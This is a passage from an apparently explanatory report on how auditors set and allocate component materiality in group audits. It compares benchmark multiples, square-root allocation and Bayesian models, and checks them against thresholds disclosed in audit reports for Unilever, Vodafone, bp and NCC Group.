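| 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 8.3 | 5.0 |

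Glover and colleagues smoothed out these jumps. They ran the model for groups of 2 to 150 components and component risks of 4% to 10%, and described the published multiples as somewhat conservative approximations of the results. They rounded partly for convenience and partly because auditors cannot measure audit risk precisely.

The published multiples therefore reflect a good deal of judgment. For two components, the model gives 2.0 at every component risk in that range, which would set both components' thresholds at full group materiality, but the published multiple is 1.5. For most groups with more components, the published multiple is closest to the model's output at a 10% component risk, and sometimes exceeds it. Under the model, an auditor who accepted a 10% risk at each of 50 equal components and used the published multiple of 6 would exceed the tolerable number of failures 5.8% of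 the time.

### What the count of failures leaves out

A failed audit misses an error larger than its threshold, but dividing by k assumes the error equals the threshold. Suppose two component auditors, each with a threshold of $2.5 million, each miss an overstatement of $3 million. The model allows two failures, yet the group's profit is overstated by $6 million. A single missed error of $6 million would have the same effect but count as only one failure.

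The model conservatively adds failures together as if all errors were in the same direction, although opposite errors would partly cancel. This also limits how high its multiples can rise. In a very large group with a 5% component risk, about one component audit in twenty fails, so the unrounded multiple levels off at 20, whereas √n keeps growing.

More seriously, the model, like the 23% calculation, leaves out all misstatements below the thresholds. Five undetected overstatements of $2 million each would overstate the group's profit by $10 million, and the model would record no failures.

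Glover and colleagues respond to this objection as they do to systematic errors, by saying that group-level controls and communication between audit teams reduce the risk. That may well be true of a particular group, but the calculation does not include controls, so a group with excellent controls gets the same multiple of 2.5 as a group with hardly any. Their response therefore gives the group auditor a reason to examine the controls before using the table, but no way to adjust the multiple for what the examination finds.

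The argument for 2.5 is that it is close to the 2.24 given for a 5% target by the normal model, which includes errors of every size, even small ones. Anyone defending a threshold of $2.5 million would do better to argue that the subsidiaries' errors are independent and that an 8% risk is acceptable than to cite the 0.12% from the binomial calculation.

### Dividing the total among unequal subsidiaries

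Few groups have five equal subsidiaries, so the Journal of Accountancy article describes two ways for the group auditor to divide the total according to component size. Pro rata allocation gives each component a share equal to its share of revenue. Square-root allocation gives it a share equal to the square root of its revenue, divided by the sum of the square roots of all the components' revenues. Other measures of size, such as assets, would also work.

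The article applies the benchmark multiple and square-root allocation to a hypothetical Company 1, which has five components, revenue of $200 million and group materiality of $1 million. The multiple of 2.5 gives $2.5 million to allocate across the components.

| Component's revenue | Pro rata threshold | Square-root threshold |
|---|---|---|
| $60 million | $750,000 | $622,869 |
| $50 million | $625,000 | $568,591 |
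| $40 million | $500,000 | $508,524 |
| $30 million | $375,000 | $440,415 |
| $20 million | $250,000 | $359,601 |

The largest component has three times the revenue of the smallest, so its pro rata threshold is three times as high, but its square-root threshold is only 1.73 times as high. Square-root allocation shifts part of the allowance from large components to small ones, so auditors test the large ones more closely and the small ones less closely than under pro rata allocation. The group partner then adjusts the amounts for each component's known risks.

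How the auditor divides the $2.5 million also changes the group's risk. If errors are independent and normally distributed, with a 5% risk at each threshold, the chance of a total error above $1 million is 9.8% under pro rata allocation, 8.5% under square-root allocation and 8% with five equal thresholds. Each error's variance grows with the square of its threshold, so one very high threshold adds more risk than several moderate ones with the same total.

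Large components need two further limits. First, every component's materiality must be lower than group materiality, as the IAASB's revised ISA 600 requires. Second, when a few components dominate a group, their combined materiality needs its own cap. Glover and colleagues give the example of a group with three large components and 35 small ones. The table's multiple for 38 components is 5.5, but the three large ones together should not get more than 2 times group materiality, the multiple for a group of three.

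The reason is that the 35 small components add little to the accounts but a lot to the multiple. If group materiality were $5 million, the multiple of 5.5 would make $27.5 million available. Three components with 80% of the revenue would receive $22 million of it pro rata, or more than $7 million each if they were equal in size.

Both limits constrain the allocation for the article's Company 2, where group materiality is $2.65 million and the three largest components may have no more than $5.3 million between them. Pro rata allocation would give them $6.25 million, and the largest alone would exceed group materiality. Square-root allocation would give them $5,518,097, which is still over the $5.3 million limit, so the group partner has to set the amounts by hand.

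### Why square roots

The 2008 article gives the square root as one example of a weighting and does not derive it. The square root can be justified by asking how to minimize the total amount of testing.

A lower threshold raises testing costs because it requires larger samples. An earlier version of the PCAOB's sampling standard directed auditors to consider tolerable misstatement when choosing a sample size, along with the acceptable risk of wrongly passing an account and the characteristics of the items. Suppose an auditor uses monetary-unit sampling on a component with revenue R, including invented sales equal to the threshold T. Each dollar the auditor selects has a T/R chance of being invented, so keeping the chance of missing all the invented sales at 5% requires a sample of about 3R/T items.

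For the smallest component of Company 1, with revenue of $20 million, this means 240 items at the pro rata threshold of $250,000 and 167 items at the square-root threshold of $359,601.

Now suppose that the auditor has a fixed total of thresholds to share out and can move a dollar of it from one component to another. Raising a component's threshold by a dollar saves testing in proportion to R/T². If that saving is larger at one component than at another, moving the dollar there reduces the total sample. The auditor can stop only when R/T² is the same everywhere, and this requires

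T proportional to √R.

In Company 1, square-root allocation needs 1,160 items in all, only about 3% fewer than the 1,200 needed under either pro rata allocation or five equal thresholds of $500,000. Pro rata allocation needs 240 items at every component, while equal thresholds need more items at the large components than at the small ones.

Square-root allocation saves more when subsidiaries differ more in size. Suppose one subsidiary has revenue of $160 million, four others have $10 million each, and the auditor again has $2.5 million to allocate. Pro rata allocation again requires 1,200 items, while square-root allocation requires 768. But the large subsidiary's threshold would be $1.25 million, above the group materiality of $1 million. If the auditor caps it just below $1 million and divides the rest equally among the other four, the total sample is about 800 items, which keeps most of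 the saving. The group's risk under the normal independent model is then about 12%.

That last figure points to a flaw in the derivation, which holds the sum of the thresholds fixed. If errors are independent, the group's risk depends on the sum of their squares, and an auditor with a target for that risk should hold the squares fixed instead. Raising a threshold by a dollar still saves testing in proportion to R/T², but it now uses up the allowance in proportion to T. The auditor has to equalise R/T³, and so

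T is proportional to the cube root of R.

For Company 1 and a 5% group risk, cube roots give thresholds from about $516,000 for the largest component to $358,000 for the smallest. These add up to $2.22 million, and the audit needs about 1,312 items. When scaled down to meet the same 5% target, square-root thresholds require 1,319 items and pro rata thresholds require 1,423.

Choosing between square roots and cube roots therefore changes the amount of testing by only seven items out of 1,300. The total of the thresholds matters far more. Lowering the square-root thresholds enough to reduce the group's risk from 8.5% to 5% takes about 160 extra items, or 14% more testing. These counts leave out the fixed cost of auditing each component, such as learning how its accounting system works, and they assume that a dollar of revenue is equally likely to be wrong in every subsidiary.

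### Where the rule came from

The idea of allocating materiality among the parts of an audit predates the 2008 article. Kinney (1986), in *Audit Technology and Preferences for Auditing Standards*, cites a 1983 Journal of Accountancy article by Zuber, Elliott, Leisenring and Kinney himself, and describes it as a technique for allocating materiality among accounts to control the risk of an undetected material error in the whole. The problem has the same form as in group audits, with receivables and stock in place of subsidiaries. His description does not mention square roots, so it is plausible but not established that the 2008 formula derives from the 1983 technique.

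To find out why some audit firms welcomed such techniques and others did not, Kinney compared the positions of 22 American firms on six disputed proposals for auditing standards. Firms with structured methods, which relied on statistical sampling and set rules for combining test results, tended to support proposals that added structure. For the proposed standard on audit risk and materiality, the rank correlation between a firm's degree of structure and its support was 0.82 among the 16 firms with a recorded position. Firm size made no significant difference.

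The benchmark multiples later spread through professional guidance. According to the Journal of Accountancy's 2014 article on component materiality, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants illustrated the model in a 2013 risk alert on group audits. ICAEW's *Materiality in the audit of financial statements*, a 2017 guide for smaller firms, lists several common approaches, including a cap on total component materiality that rises with the number of components. It also lists two approaches without such a cap, where auditors either scale each component's materiality to its size or adopt the materiality from its local statutory audit.

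The 2026 slides present the table as one option among several. They reject dividing group performance materiality by the number of components as illogical over-auditing. To allocate the total, they offer a method called "sum of squares", whereas the 2008 article uses a sum of square roots. If an auditor squared the component revenues of Company 1, the largest component's threshold would be nine times that of the smallest.

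### Using the multiples under the current standard

Glover and colleagues divided group materiality among components, and the resulting amounts were component materiality in the older sense. A component auditor would normally have set a lower amount for testing. The current ISA 600, however, has only component performance materiality.

The old ISA 600 did not expressly rule out setting a component's performance materiality above the group's. The 2017 ICAEW guide describes a group whose performance materiality is 80% of group materiality. One component's materiality is 90% of group materiality, and its performance materiality is 90% of that, or 81% of group materiality. The guide advises keeping the component's performance materiality below the group's.

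Under the current standard, an auditor could apply the multiple of 2.5 to either group materiality or group performance materiality. Applying it to group materiality of $5 million gives each of the five subsidiaries $2.5 million, while applying it to group performance materiality of $3.75 million gives each $1.875 million. The ICAEW slides apply the multiples to group materiality but present this as a way to calculate component performance materiality. This calculation omits the old working amount, so the threshold that governs the tests is a third higher than it would be with a working amount set at 75% of materiality.

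Thresholds of $2.5 million and $1.875 million are both below the $3.75 million ceiling, but their risks are quite different. If errors are normal and independent, the chance that the group total exceeds $5 million is about 8% with the higher threshold and 1.9% with the lower one, which happens to meet the 2% target that the binomial model started from. With a correlation of 0.3, the chances rise to 24% and 12%.

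In small groups, the multiples can produce component thresholds that equal group performance materiality, although they must be below it. For two equal subsidiaries, the multiple of 1.5 gives each a threshold of $3.75 million, the same as group performance materiality. Pro rata allocation has the same problem at Company 1 if group performance materiality is 75% of $1 million, because the largest component's threshold is exactly $750,000. Square-root allocation gives that component a threshold of $622,869, which meets the requirement.

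The slides' worked example does not follow the table. An invented software group has materiality of £590,000 and four operating subsidiaries. The ICAEW presenters set the threshold for three of them at £351,050, which is 70% of group performance materiality, and lower the fourth to £250,000 because that business carries more risk. The four thresholds add up to about £1.3 million, or 2.2 times group materiality, compared with the table's multiple of 2.0 for four components. All four are still below the current standard's ceiling.

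## Bayesian models of group assurance

In 2013, Stewart and Kinney built a model that takes account of what the auditor knows about the group, which the binomial model behind the benchmark multiples leaves out. They argued that the methods then in use lacked theoretical support and could either miss the audit's objective or meet it at excessive cost. Trevor Stewart retired as a Deloitte partner in 2009, according to his Rutgers profile, *Trevor R. Stewart*, and wrote his doctoral thesis on the same problem at VU University Amsterdam.

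Stewart and Kinney started from the audit risk model, in which an auditor multiplies the chance that a material error exists by the chances that controls and tests miss it. Leslie's example with the 75% chance of error is a calculation of this kind for a single set of accounts. Stewart and Kinney generalised the model so that a group auditor can combine the assurance from several components with knowledge of the group's structure, controls and circumstances. The worked figures below illustrate the Bayesian approach and are not Stewart and Kinney's results.

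### From a clean test to a range of possible errors

A Bayesian auditor begins with a prior distribution, which gives a probability to each possible amount of error before any testing. The auditor then uses Bayes' rule to update those probabilities with the test results, producing the posterior distribution. *The Bayesian Approach to Audit Evidence* (Derks, de Swart and colleagues, 2025) points out that this suits the way auditors work, because auditing standards describe audit evidence as cumulative. In a group audit, each component contributes a distribution of possible remaining errors instead of a pass or a fail.

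Suppose one of the five subsidiaries in the example has revenue R of $100 million, and the component auditor picks m of those dollars at random. If x dollars of the revenue are invented, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about e^(−mx/R). Suppose also that the auditor began with a flat prior, which treats every amount of overstatement as equally plausible. After a clean sample, the posterior density of x is proportional to

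e^(−mx/R).

This is an exponential distribution with mean R/m. Smaller overstatements are more plausible than larger ones, and understatements do not occur. The 95th percentile is about three times the mean, or 3R/m. A clean sample of 3R/T items, the sample size used to derive the square-root allocation, therefore leaves a 5% probability of an overstatement above T. For a threshold of $2.5 million, the auditor needs 120 items, and the expected overstatement after a clean result is about $830,000.

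### Adding up one-sided errors

If the five subsidiaries' errors are independent and exponential with the same mean, their sum follows a gamma distribution. Its 95th percentile is 9.15 times the mean of a single error. For the group to have a 5% risk, that percentile must equal M, so each mean must be M/9.15. The threshold is three times the mean, which gives

T = (3.00/9.15)M ≈ 0.33M.

In the example, each subsidiary gets a threshold of $1.64 million. The five thresholds add up to $8.2 million, an aggregate multiple of 1.64. The next table compares this model with the earlier ones.

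| Number of components | Multiple with exponential errors | Benchmark multiple | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 1.5 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| 10 | 1.91 | 3.5 | 3.16 |
| 20 | 2.15 | 4.5 | 4.47 |
| 50 | 2.41 | 6.0 | 7.07 |

For 100 components, the exponential model gives a multiple of 2.56, and the multiple never exceeds 3, however large the group. In a very large group, the random variation in individual errors averages out, leaving their expected total. Each component's expected overstatement is a third of its threshold, so when the thresholds add up to three times group materiality, the expected error alone equals group materiality.

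### One threshold and three risks

At the benchmark threshold of $2.5 million, the exponential model gives a 29% chance that the group's overstatement exceeds $5 million. The normal model gives 7% when the auditor counts only overstatements, and the binomial calculation behind the benchmark gives 0.12%.

The gap between 29% and 7% comes from the difference in average error. In the normal model, overstatements and understatements are equally likely, so the expected total is zero. Exponential errors cannot cancel, so their expected total is $4.2 million, which leaves only $0.8 million before the group reaches materiality. The exponential total is less spread out than the normal total, with a standard deviation of $1.9 million against $3.4 million. Judging by the older studies of accounting errors, one-sided errors are the better assumption for receivables and two-sided errors for inventory.

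The 0.12% is the probability that three or more of the five components each contain an undetected error above their own threshold. It would be the same in the normal and exponential models, since each component there also has an independent 5% chance of exceeding its threshold. Materially wrong group accounts are a different event, so a group can have a 0.12% risk of three or more failed audits and a 29% risk of materially wrong accounts. The table breaks down the 29%.

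| Components with an overstatement above $2.5 million | Probability | Probability of this and a group total above $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4% | 10.6% |
| One | 20.4% | 15.8% |
| Two | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Three or more | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All cases | 100% | 28.6% |

More than a third of the risk comes from cases in which every subsidiary is within its threshold, so the binomial model would count no failures. The model also allows two failures, but here two failures always make the group accounts materially wrong, because two overstatements above $2.5 million total more than $5 million.

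The Journal of Accountancy note concedes the omission of small errors. When errors all run in the same direction, that omission is much too large for an auditor to treat as a minor detail.

### What five flat priors assume about the total

The 29% has its own weakness if it rests on flat priors. An auditor who treats every amount as equally plausible in each of five subsidiaries is implicitly treating larger totals as more plausible. Five amounts can add up to $10 million in many more ways than to $5 million, so before any testing the auditor treats a total of $10 million as 16 times as plausible as one of $5 million.

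Derks, de Swart and Wetzels (2022) warn about this effect in *Een Bayesiaanse blik op gestratificeerde steekproeven heeft voordelen voor de auditor*, a Dutch article on combining samples from separate strata such as branches or subsidiaries. If an auditor gives each stratum a vague prior and then adds up the posteriors, the uncertainty in the priors accumulates, and with many strata the result is very conservative. The group of 50 units with a benchmark multiple of 6 is an extreme case. After 50 clean tests, the expected overstatement under the exponential model is still $10 million, which is twice group materiality and too high for an auditor who believed the model to sign a clean opinion.

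Alternatively, the auditor can put one flat prior on the group's total and pool the samples. With 120 clean items from each of the five subsidiaries, the auditor has 600 from total revenue of $500 million. The probability of an overstatement above $5 million is then 0.25%, against 29% when the auditor evaluates the same samples separately.

There is a good argument for the lower figure. If the group's revenue included $5 million of invented sales, the chance of drawing 600 clean items would be only about 0.25%, however the invented sales were spread across the subsidiaries. But this calculation assumes that every dollar in the group has the same chance of selection, and that every component auditor recognises an invented sale when the sample contains one. If an auditor in one subsidiary accepts forged invoices as genuine, the pooled calculation no longer holds, and the other four samples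 offer no protection against that mistake.

Derks and colleagues describe a range of models. Pooling, at one end, assumes that all strata have the same error rate. They call this a very strong assumption, but suggest that pooling may suit a group audit in which the component auditors don't know each other's results but the group auditor knows them all. Current methods are at the other end and assume that the strata are unrelated. A hierarchical model lies between the two and estimates the error rates of the strata and of the whole population together. It pulls each stratum's estimate towards the overall estimate, which introduces some bias but increases precision. The auditor can also add facts about each stratum, such as a branch's revenue or number of employees, if they help to predict its error rate.

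Similarity between subsidiaries therefore makes their errors more likely to add up, which is why the correlation formula lowers the thresholds. It also means that a clean sample in one subsidiary is evidence about the other four. An auditor who plans and evaluates five separate tests has to work to the lower thresholds but makes no use of what each sample shows about the other subsidiaries.

### Group-level controls and subgroups

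Stewart and Kinney's numerical results suggested that an efficient group audit depends heavily on group-level controls and structured subgroups of components. A small calculation shows why knowledge of controls can matter a lot.

With flat priors, the component auditors need 183 clean items from each subsidiary to meet the 5% target, which corresponds to the threshold of $1.64 million. Suppose the group auditor concludes from examining the group's controls over sales that each subsidiary's overstatement, before any testing, follows an exponential distribution with a mean of $2 million. By Bayes' rule, this prior is equivalent to a clean sample of 50 items, because such a sample from revenue of $100 million would also leave a mean of $2 million. The component auditors then need only 133 items from each subsidiary, and the threshold for planning their tests rises to $2.25 million.

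However, the group auditor has used the same conclusion about controls five times. If the controls were not working in any of the subsidiaries, and the auditor had no other prior knowledge, the 133 clean items would leave a group risk of 21% instead of 5%. If there is still a 10% chance after the clean results that the controls had failed throughout the group, the overall risk is about 6.6%. The excess over 5% is modest, but it rises with the auditor's doubt about the controls, and a model that treats the five priors as independent leaves it out.

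In this example, subgroups save more work than controls do. The same $500 million of revenue comes from 100 equal branches instead of five subsidiaries, and the auditor again starts with flat priors.

| How the auditor tests the 100 branches | Threshold for each tested population | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| Each branch separately | $128,000 | 11,700 |
| Five subgroups of 20 branches | $1.64 million | 915 |
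| The whole group as one population | $5 million | 300 |

The very large figure in the first row comes partly from combining 100 flat priors and partly from testing branches separately, because a sample that has to support a conclusion about one small branch is expensive relative to that branch's revenue. To test a subgroup as one population, the auditor must be able to sample from all 20 branches' sales together, which usually requires a common system. The result is also weak evidence about any single branch, because 183 items average about nine per branch.

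### The efficient materiality frontier

Many combinations of thresholds can give the group auditor the same assurance. Some are wasteful, because the auditor could raise one threshold without lowering another and still meet the objective. The rest form what Stewart and Kinney call an "efficient materiality frontier", and their model finds the optimal solution on it.

The frontier is easiest to picture for a group with two subsidiaries, with revenues of $160 million and $40 million. Group materiality is still $5 million, and errors are exponentially distributed. Each row of the table gives a group risk of exactly 5%.

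| Threshold for the large subsidiary | Threshold for the small subsidiary | Total items tested |
|---|---|---|
| $3.16 million | $3.16 million | 190 |
| $3.9 million | $2.29 million | 175 |
| $4.5 million | $1.27 million | 201 |

The combination that requires the fewest items is close to the middle row. The large subsidiary gets the higher threshold because removing an item from its sample reduces assurance by less. Beyond a certain point, though, raising that threshold forces the small subsidiary's threshold so low that its sample grows by more than the large subsidiary's shrinks. With group performance materiality of $3.75 million, ISA 600 rules out the $3.9 million threshold. A threshold just below $3.75 million, combined with $2.49 million for the small subsidiary, takes 176 items, so the rule adds almost nothing to the auditor's sample here.

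Local law can also fix one of the thresholds by requiring a statutory audit, and Stewart and Kinney's model allows for this constraint. Suppose one of the five equal subsidiaries already needs an audit with a threshold of $500,000. The exponential model then lets the other four thresholds rise from $1.64 million to $1.86 million, which saves about 90 items across the four. The statutory audit takes about 600 items, over 400 more than the group audit would need at that subsidiary. A group auditor should therefore use a statutory audit where one exists, but would not order one just for the group audit.

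When thresholds are unequal, the exponential or gamma errors have different means, and their sum has no simple formula. Stewart, Strijbosch and colleagues (2007), in *A Simple Approximation to the Convolution of Gamma Distributions*, found that a single gamma distribution approximates the sum very closely. The approximation is better when the sum has more than two parts, and it is particularly good in the upper percentiles that auditors rely on. For the group with the statutory audit, a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance as the total has a 95th percentile of $4.99 million, which an auditor can calculate in a spreadsheet. The exact value is $5 million.

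### How many components to audit

The discussion so far has assumed that auditors work at every component. That is often infeasible in a group with hundreds of shops or depots, so the group auditor has to decide how many to leave out. Graham, Bedard and Dutta (2017) addressed this decision in *Managing group audit risk in a multicomponent audit setting*, for groups whose components are far apart and differ in risk. They noted that auditing standards do not explain how much of such a group an auditor must select to support a clean opinion.

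Their step-by-step method gives the minimum number of component audits needed to keep the overall risk of material misstatement low. It accounts for the risk that unaudited components contain errors and the risk that auditors miss errors in the components they visit, because they test only samples. The method combines basic statistics with the auditor's judgment and experience.

A simplified case shows how the two risks interact. Suppose a group has 100 equal branches, group materiality of $5 million, and no branch that could plausibly hide an overstatement of more than $500,000. It would then take at least ten bad branches to reach $5 million. If the auditor picks branches at random and always recognises a bad one, 25 visits are needed to bring the chance of missing all ten below 5% (to 4.8%). If the auditor has a 20% chance of overlooking the problem at each bad branch visited, meeting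 the same 5% limit takes 32 visits.

Finding one bad branch gives the group auditor a reason to look further, but it doesn't show the size of the group's total error. The calculation therefore depends on the auditor following up the first bad branch instead of dismissing it as an isolated case.

The number of visits needed depends heavily on how much a single branch could hide. If the limit is $250,000, it takes 20 bad branches to reach $5 million, and 13 visits are enough when auditors recognise every bad branch. If the limit is $1 million, five bad branches are enough to reach that total, and the auditor has to visit 45. Because branches differ in practice, an auditor would normally visit the largest and riskiest ones and use the calculation for the rest, where assuming a common limit is easier to defend.

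In some groups, auditors cannot examine all the components, and the few largest do not provide enough evidence. Auditors then have to show why the number of components they chose was sufficient. *Managing Group Audit Risk in a Multicomponent Audit Setting* (Graham, Bedard and Dutta, 2018), a shorter article for practitioners, describes this difficulty as a long-standing concern of regulators and auditors.

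### Inputs that no one can measure

One objection to all these models is that their inputs are judgments. Auditors cannot measure whether knowledge of a control is worth 50 sample items, or whether a branch could hide $500,000 but not $1 million. In the illustrations, changing one such input nearly doubled the number of branches to visit, and changing the prior moved the group's risk from 0.25% to 29% with the same test results. A model with such subjective inputs can make a guess look like a calculation. Auditors under fee pressure also have a reason to choose the inputs that require the least work.

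Graham and colleagues reply that an auditor who documents the assumptions spells out the judgments behind the number of components and the extent of the work at each. Derks, de Swart and Wetzels likewise argue that Bayesian statistics forces auditors to state what prior knowledge they are using. The reply is partly convincing, because an auditor who takes 2.5 from a table has also made assumptions about correlation and the direction of errors, but has not written them down. An inspector can compare a stated limit of $500,000 per branch with the stock each branch holds and the errors found in earlier years, but can do little with a file that records only a threshold and the words "professional judgment".

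Documenting an input does not make it accurate, though, and some inputs are easier to check than others. Past audits provide some evidence on the size and direction of errors, but much less on whether a control would fail in all five subsidiaries at once, since auditors may never have seen that happen. For such inputs, running the model with several values is more informative than defending one. If $1.64 million is adequate under every plausible assumption and $2.5 million only under the favourable ones, that result is useful even if the auditor does not know which assumption is true.

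Few auditors have adopted such methods, although Leslie predicted in 1984 that complex models would be an integral part of the audit within the foreseeable future. *Bayesian Benefits for Auditing* (Derks, 2023) quotes the explanation in Stewart's 2013 thesis. According to Stewart, accounting firms cut back basic research on auditing to develop new services, and universities then taught and studied quantitative methods less. Practitioners also found the methods hard to apply and to combine with professional judgment, and firms doubted that the training would pay for itself. Derks judged that this account still held ten years later, and attributed the continuing neglect to a lack of guidance, proficiency and easy-to-use tools.

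## Thresholds in published audit reports and firms' guidance

Audit firms keep the working papers behind their component thresholds private, but in Britain their reports on listed companies often disclose group materiality, group performance materiality, and the lowest and highest component amounts. Readers can use these figures to roughly check real audits against the models.

### Amounts in four audit reports

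KPMG audited the consumer goods company Unilever for 2025, and its audit report is in Unilever's annual report (Unilever, 2026). EY audited the telecoms company Vodafone for the year to March 2026, and Deloitte audited the oil company bp for 2025. The fourth group, NCC Group, is a much smaller cyber security company.

| Group | Group materiality | Group performance materiality | Component amounts | Components in scope | Highest amount as share of group performance materiality |
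|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilever | €500m | €375m | €5m–€340m (materiality) | 42 | 91% |
| Vodafone | €270m | €200m | €39m–€200m (performance materiality) | 17 | 100% |
| bp | $700m | $455m | $205m–$364m (performance materiality) | 135, plus 25 with specific procedures | 80% |
| NCC Group | £3.0m | £2.25m | £0.88m–£2.33m (materiality) | 8 | 103% |

The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable, because two of the auditors disclose component materiality and the other two disclose component performance materiality. ISA 600 limits the amount used for testing, so component materiality can exceed group performance materiality without breaking the rule. At the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, the highest component materiality for 2025 was £1,097,050, and group performance materiality was £866,100. If the component auditor tested to 75% of component materiality, the testing threshold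 would be about £823,000, or 95% of group performance materiality.

At Vodafone, the highest component performance materiality equals group performance materiality, although the standard requires a lower amount wherever figures are split across components. The two amounts were also equal the year before, at €160 million. Rounding may explain the match, since 75% of €270 million is €202.5 million. EY may also have used the full amount only for balances held in a single component.

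Deloitte's thresholds for bp appear to be set as percentages of group performance materiality. The highest was 80% in both 2024 and 2025, while the lowest rose from 35% to 45%. The lowest threshold therefore rose from $182 million to $205 million, although group materiality fell from $800 million to $700 million.

In a group with five equal subsidiaries and group performance materiality of $3.75 million, setting each subsidiary's threshold at 45% or 80% of that amount gives $1.69 million or $3 million. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the risk that the group's total error exceeds $5 million is 0.9% at the lower threshold and 14% at the higher one.

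### Bounds on the aggregate multiple

None of the four auditors discloses the amount for every component, but a range limits the possible total. At least one component must be at each end of the range, so the total is lowest if one component is at the top and all the others are at the bottom, and highest if only one is at the bottom. The table shows the lowest and highest totals as multiples of group materiality and compares them with three of the models, each with equal thresholds and a similar number of components.

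| Group | Lowest possible multiple | Highest possible multiple | Benchmark multiple | Square-root rule | Exponential errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unilever (42) | 2.2 | 22.9 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Vodafone (17) | 3.1 | 11.4 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 2.1 |
| NCC Group (8) | 2.8 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The lower bounds are more informative than the upper bounds, which are too loose to be of much use. This is especially true for Vodafone, because EY also discloses that the parent company, one of the 17 components, had a threshold of €43 million. The lowest possible total has one component at €200 million, the parent at €43 million and the other 15 at €39 million. If errors are normal and independent, and each component's error has a 5% chance of exceeding its threshold, the chance that the total error exceeds €270 million is 3.7%. It rises to 14% at a correlation of 0.1 and 29% at 0.3. Any other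 allocation within the disclosed range carries more risk. EY's thresholds therefore meet a 5% target in this model only if errors are almost independent.

That calculation probably overstates the risk, because it assumes that every component's full accounts were tested separately. EY audited the full accounts of only seven of Vodafone's 17 components. At nine others it audited selected balances, and at the remaining one it carried out specified procedures. The group team audited goodwill centrally and did central work on borrowings, cash and several other balances. Purely central work creates no aggregation risk across components. For the seven full audits alone, the multiple is between 1.0 and 4.6, a range that includes both cautious and risky allocations.

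Unilever's two largest components had materiality of €190 million and €215 million, a total of 0.81 times group materiality. The benchmark table would allow 1.5 times, or €750 million, for a group of two components, so KPMG was much more cautious here than the table requires. The €340 million at the top of the range probably belongs to the parent company, because it matches the materiality for the parent's own accounts, as did the €342 million a year earlier. Shares in subsidiaries make up 98% of the parent's assets and disappear on consolidation. Without the parent, the group's multiple is at least 1.5.

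Converting materiality into working thresholds lowers the multiples further. At 75% of materiality, Unilever's lower bound of 2.2 becomes 1.6 with the parent included, and NCC Group's 2.8 becomes 2.1. NCC Group's multiple would still exceed the 1.8 that the exponential model allows for eight components, if all eight had an amount within the disclosed range.

The figures for bp do not fit the models if each of the 135 units had its own threshold. Even with 134 of them at the minimum of $205 million, the thresholds would add up to about 40 times group materiality, compared with 11.6 times under the square-root rule. Deloitte treats each unit as a component, but it may have set one threshold for all the units in a country. Its report lists 11 locations, and one threshold for each would add up to between 3.4 and 5.5 times group materiality. The lower end of that range is close to the benchmark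 of 3.5.

Many of the 135 units may also be too small to contain an error of $205 million. ICAEW's 2017 guide on materiality gives the example of a component with a threshold of £100,000, revenue of £150,000, cost of sales of £120,000 and every other balance below the threshold. Audit work using that threshold would be very unlikely to find a significant misstatement. The guide suggests lowering the threshold, limiting the work to particular procedures or leaving the component out.

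### Components with no threshold

Some of the aggregation risk comes from components where auditors do no work and set no threshold. KPMG identified 584 components at Unilever and performed procedures at 42, which covered 78% of revenue. None of the other 542 accounted for more than 0.7% of revenue, but together they accounted for 22%, or about €11 billion. If 4.5% of that revenue were fictitious, the group's sales would be overstated by about €500 million. KPMG analysed these components at an aggregated level and judged that there was no reasonable possibility of a material misstatement in them.

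bp has about 970 reporting units, of which roughly 810 were outside both the audits of balances and the specific procedures. An overstatement of $0.9 million in each would raise group profit by $729 million, more than materiality. Yet $0.9 million is a tiny fraction of the $35 million above which Deloitte reports errors to the audit committee. Deloitte considered this risk explicitly. It looked for unusual trends, compared the businesses' performance with market prices and tested group-wide controls, then concluded that the risk was sufficiently low. Those checks could reveal a sudden change across many units, but a small bias that had been there for years would be harder to see.

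An auditor can also avoid the problem by treating the whole group as one component. According to *Home for Success*, the 2025 annual report of the student housing company Unite Group, its auditor did this for the first time that year, after previously treating two joint ventures as separate components. The group team did all the work, and its scope covered 100% of revenue and net assets. This approach suits a landlord in one country better than a company that operates in 80.

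### What the ranges leave out

KPMG and EY each explain their component amounts in a sentence, citing the components' size and risk. Neither gives a formula or an assumed correlation. KPMG does report that service centres in five countries process a substantial portion of Unilever's transactions, which is a likely source of correlated errors. It tested controls at those centres and told component auditors the results of its central tests of IT systems. KPMG does not say whether the shared processing also led it to lower any thresholds.

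A range also doesn't show where most components lie. The 30 smaller components at Unilever had amounts from €5 million to €340 million, so the typical amount could be €10 million or €100 million. An investor could calculate the aggregate multiple only from the individual amounts or their total. Even then, the investor would need to know which balances each component auditor tested.

### Percentages at group level

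Component thresholds also depend on how the auditor sets materiality for the group. EY raised Vodafone's group materiality from €215 million to €270 million, mainly by moving from 2.0% to 2.5% of the company's adjusted operating earnings. At 2.0%, materiality would have been about €216 million. The lowest component threshold rose by 22% and the highest by 25%. EY attributed the increase to the completion of large changes in the company's portfolio and to the stability of the business and industry.

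KPMG's guideline sets materiality for public-interest companies at up to 5% of profit, but KPMG used 5.59% for Unilever. This kept materiality at €500 million although the profit measure had fallen. At 5%, it would have been about €447 million. KPMG's reasons were the scale of the business, the precision of the main accounting judgments, and comparisons with revenue and assets.

Group performance materiality was 75% of materiality at every group discussed here that discloses it, except bp, where it was 65%. Deloitte based the 65% on the control environment, the errors found in current and earlier years, and management's general willingness to correct them. NCC Group's auditor considered aggregation risk, among other factors, and chose an amount in the middle of its normal range. All four auditors in the first table set the threshold for reporting errors to the audit committee at about 5%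 of group materiality. These percentages are conventions that auditors adjust by judgment, and none of the reports derives them from a probability.

### Rules of thumb in professional guidance

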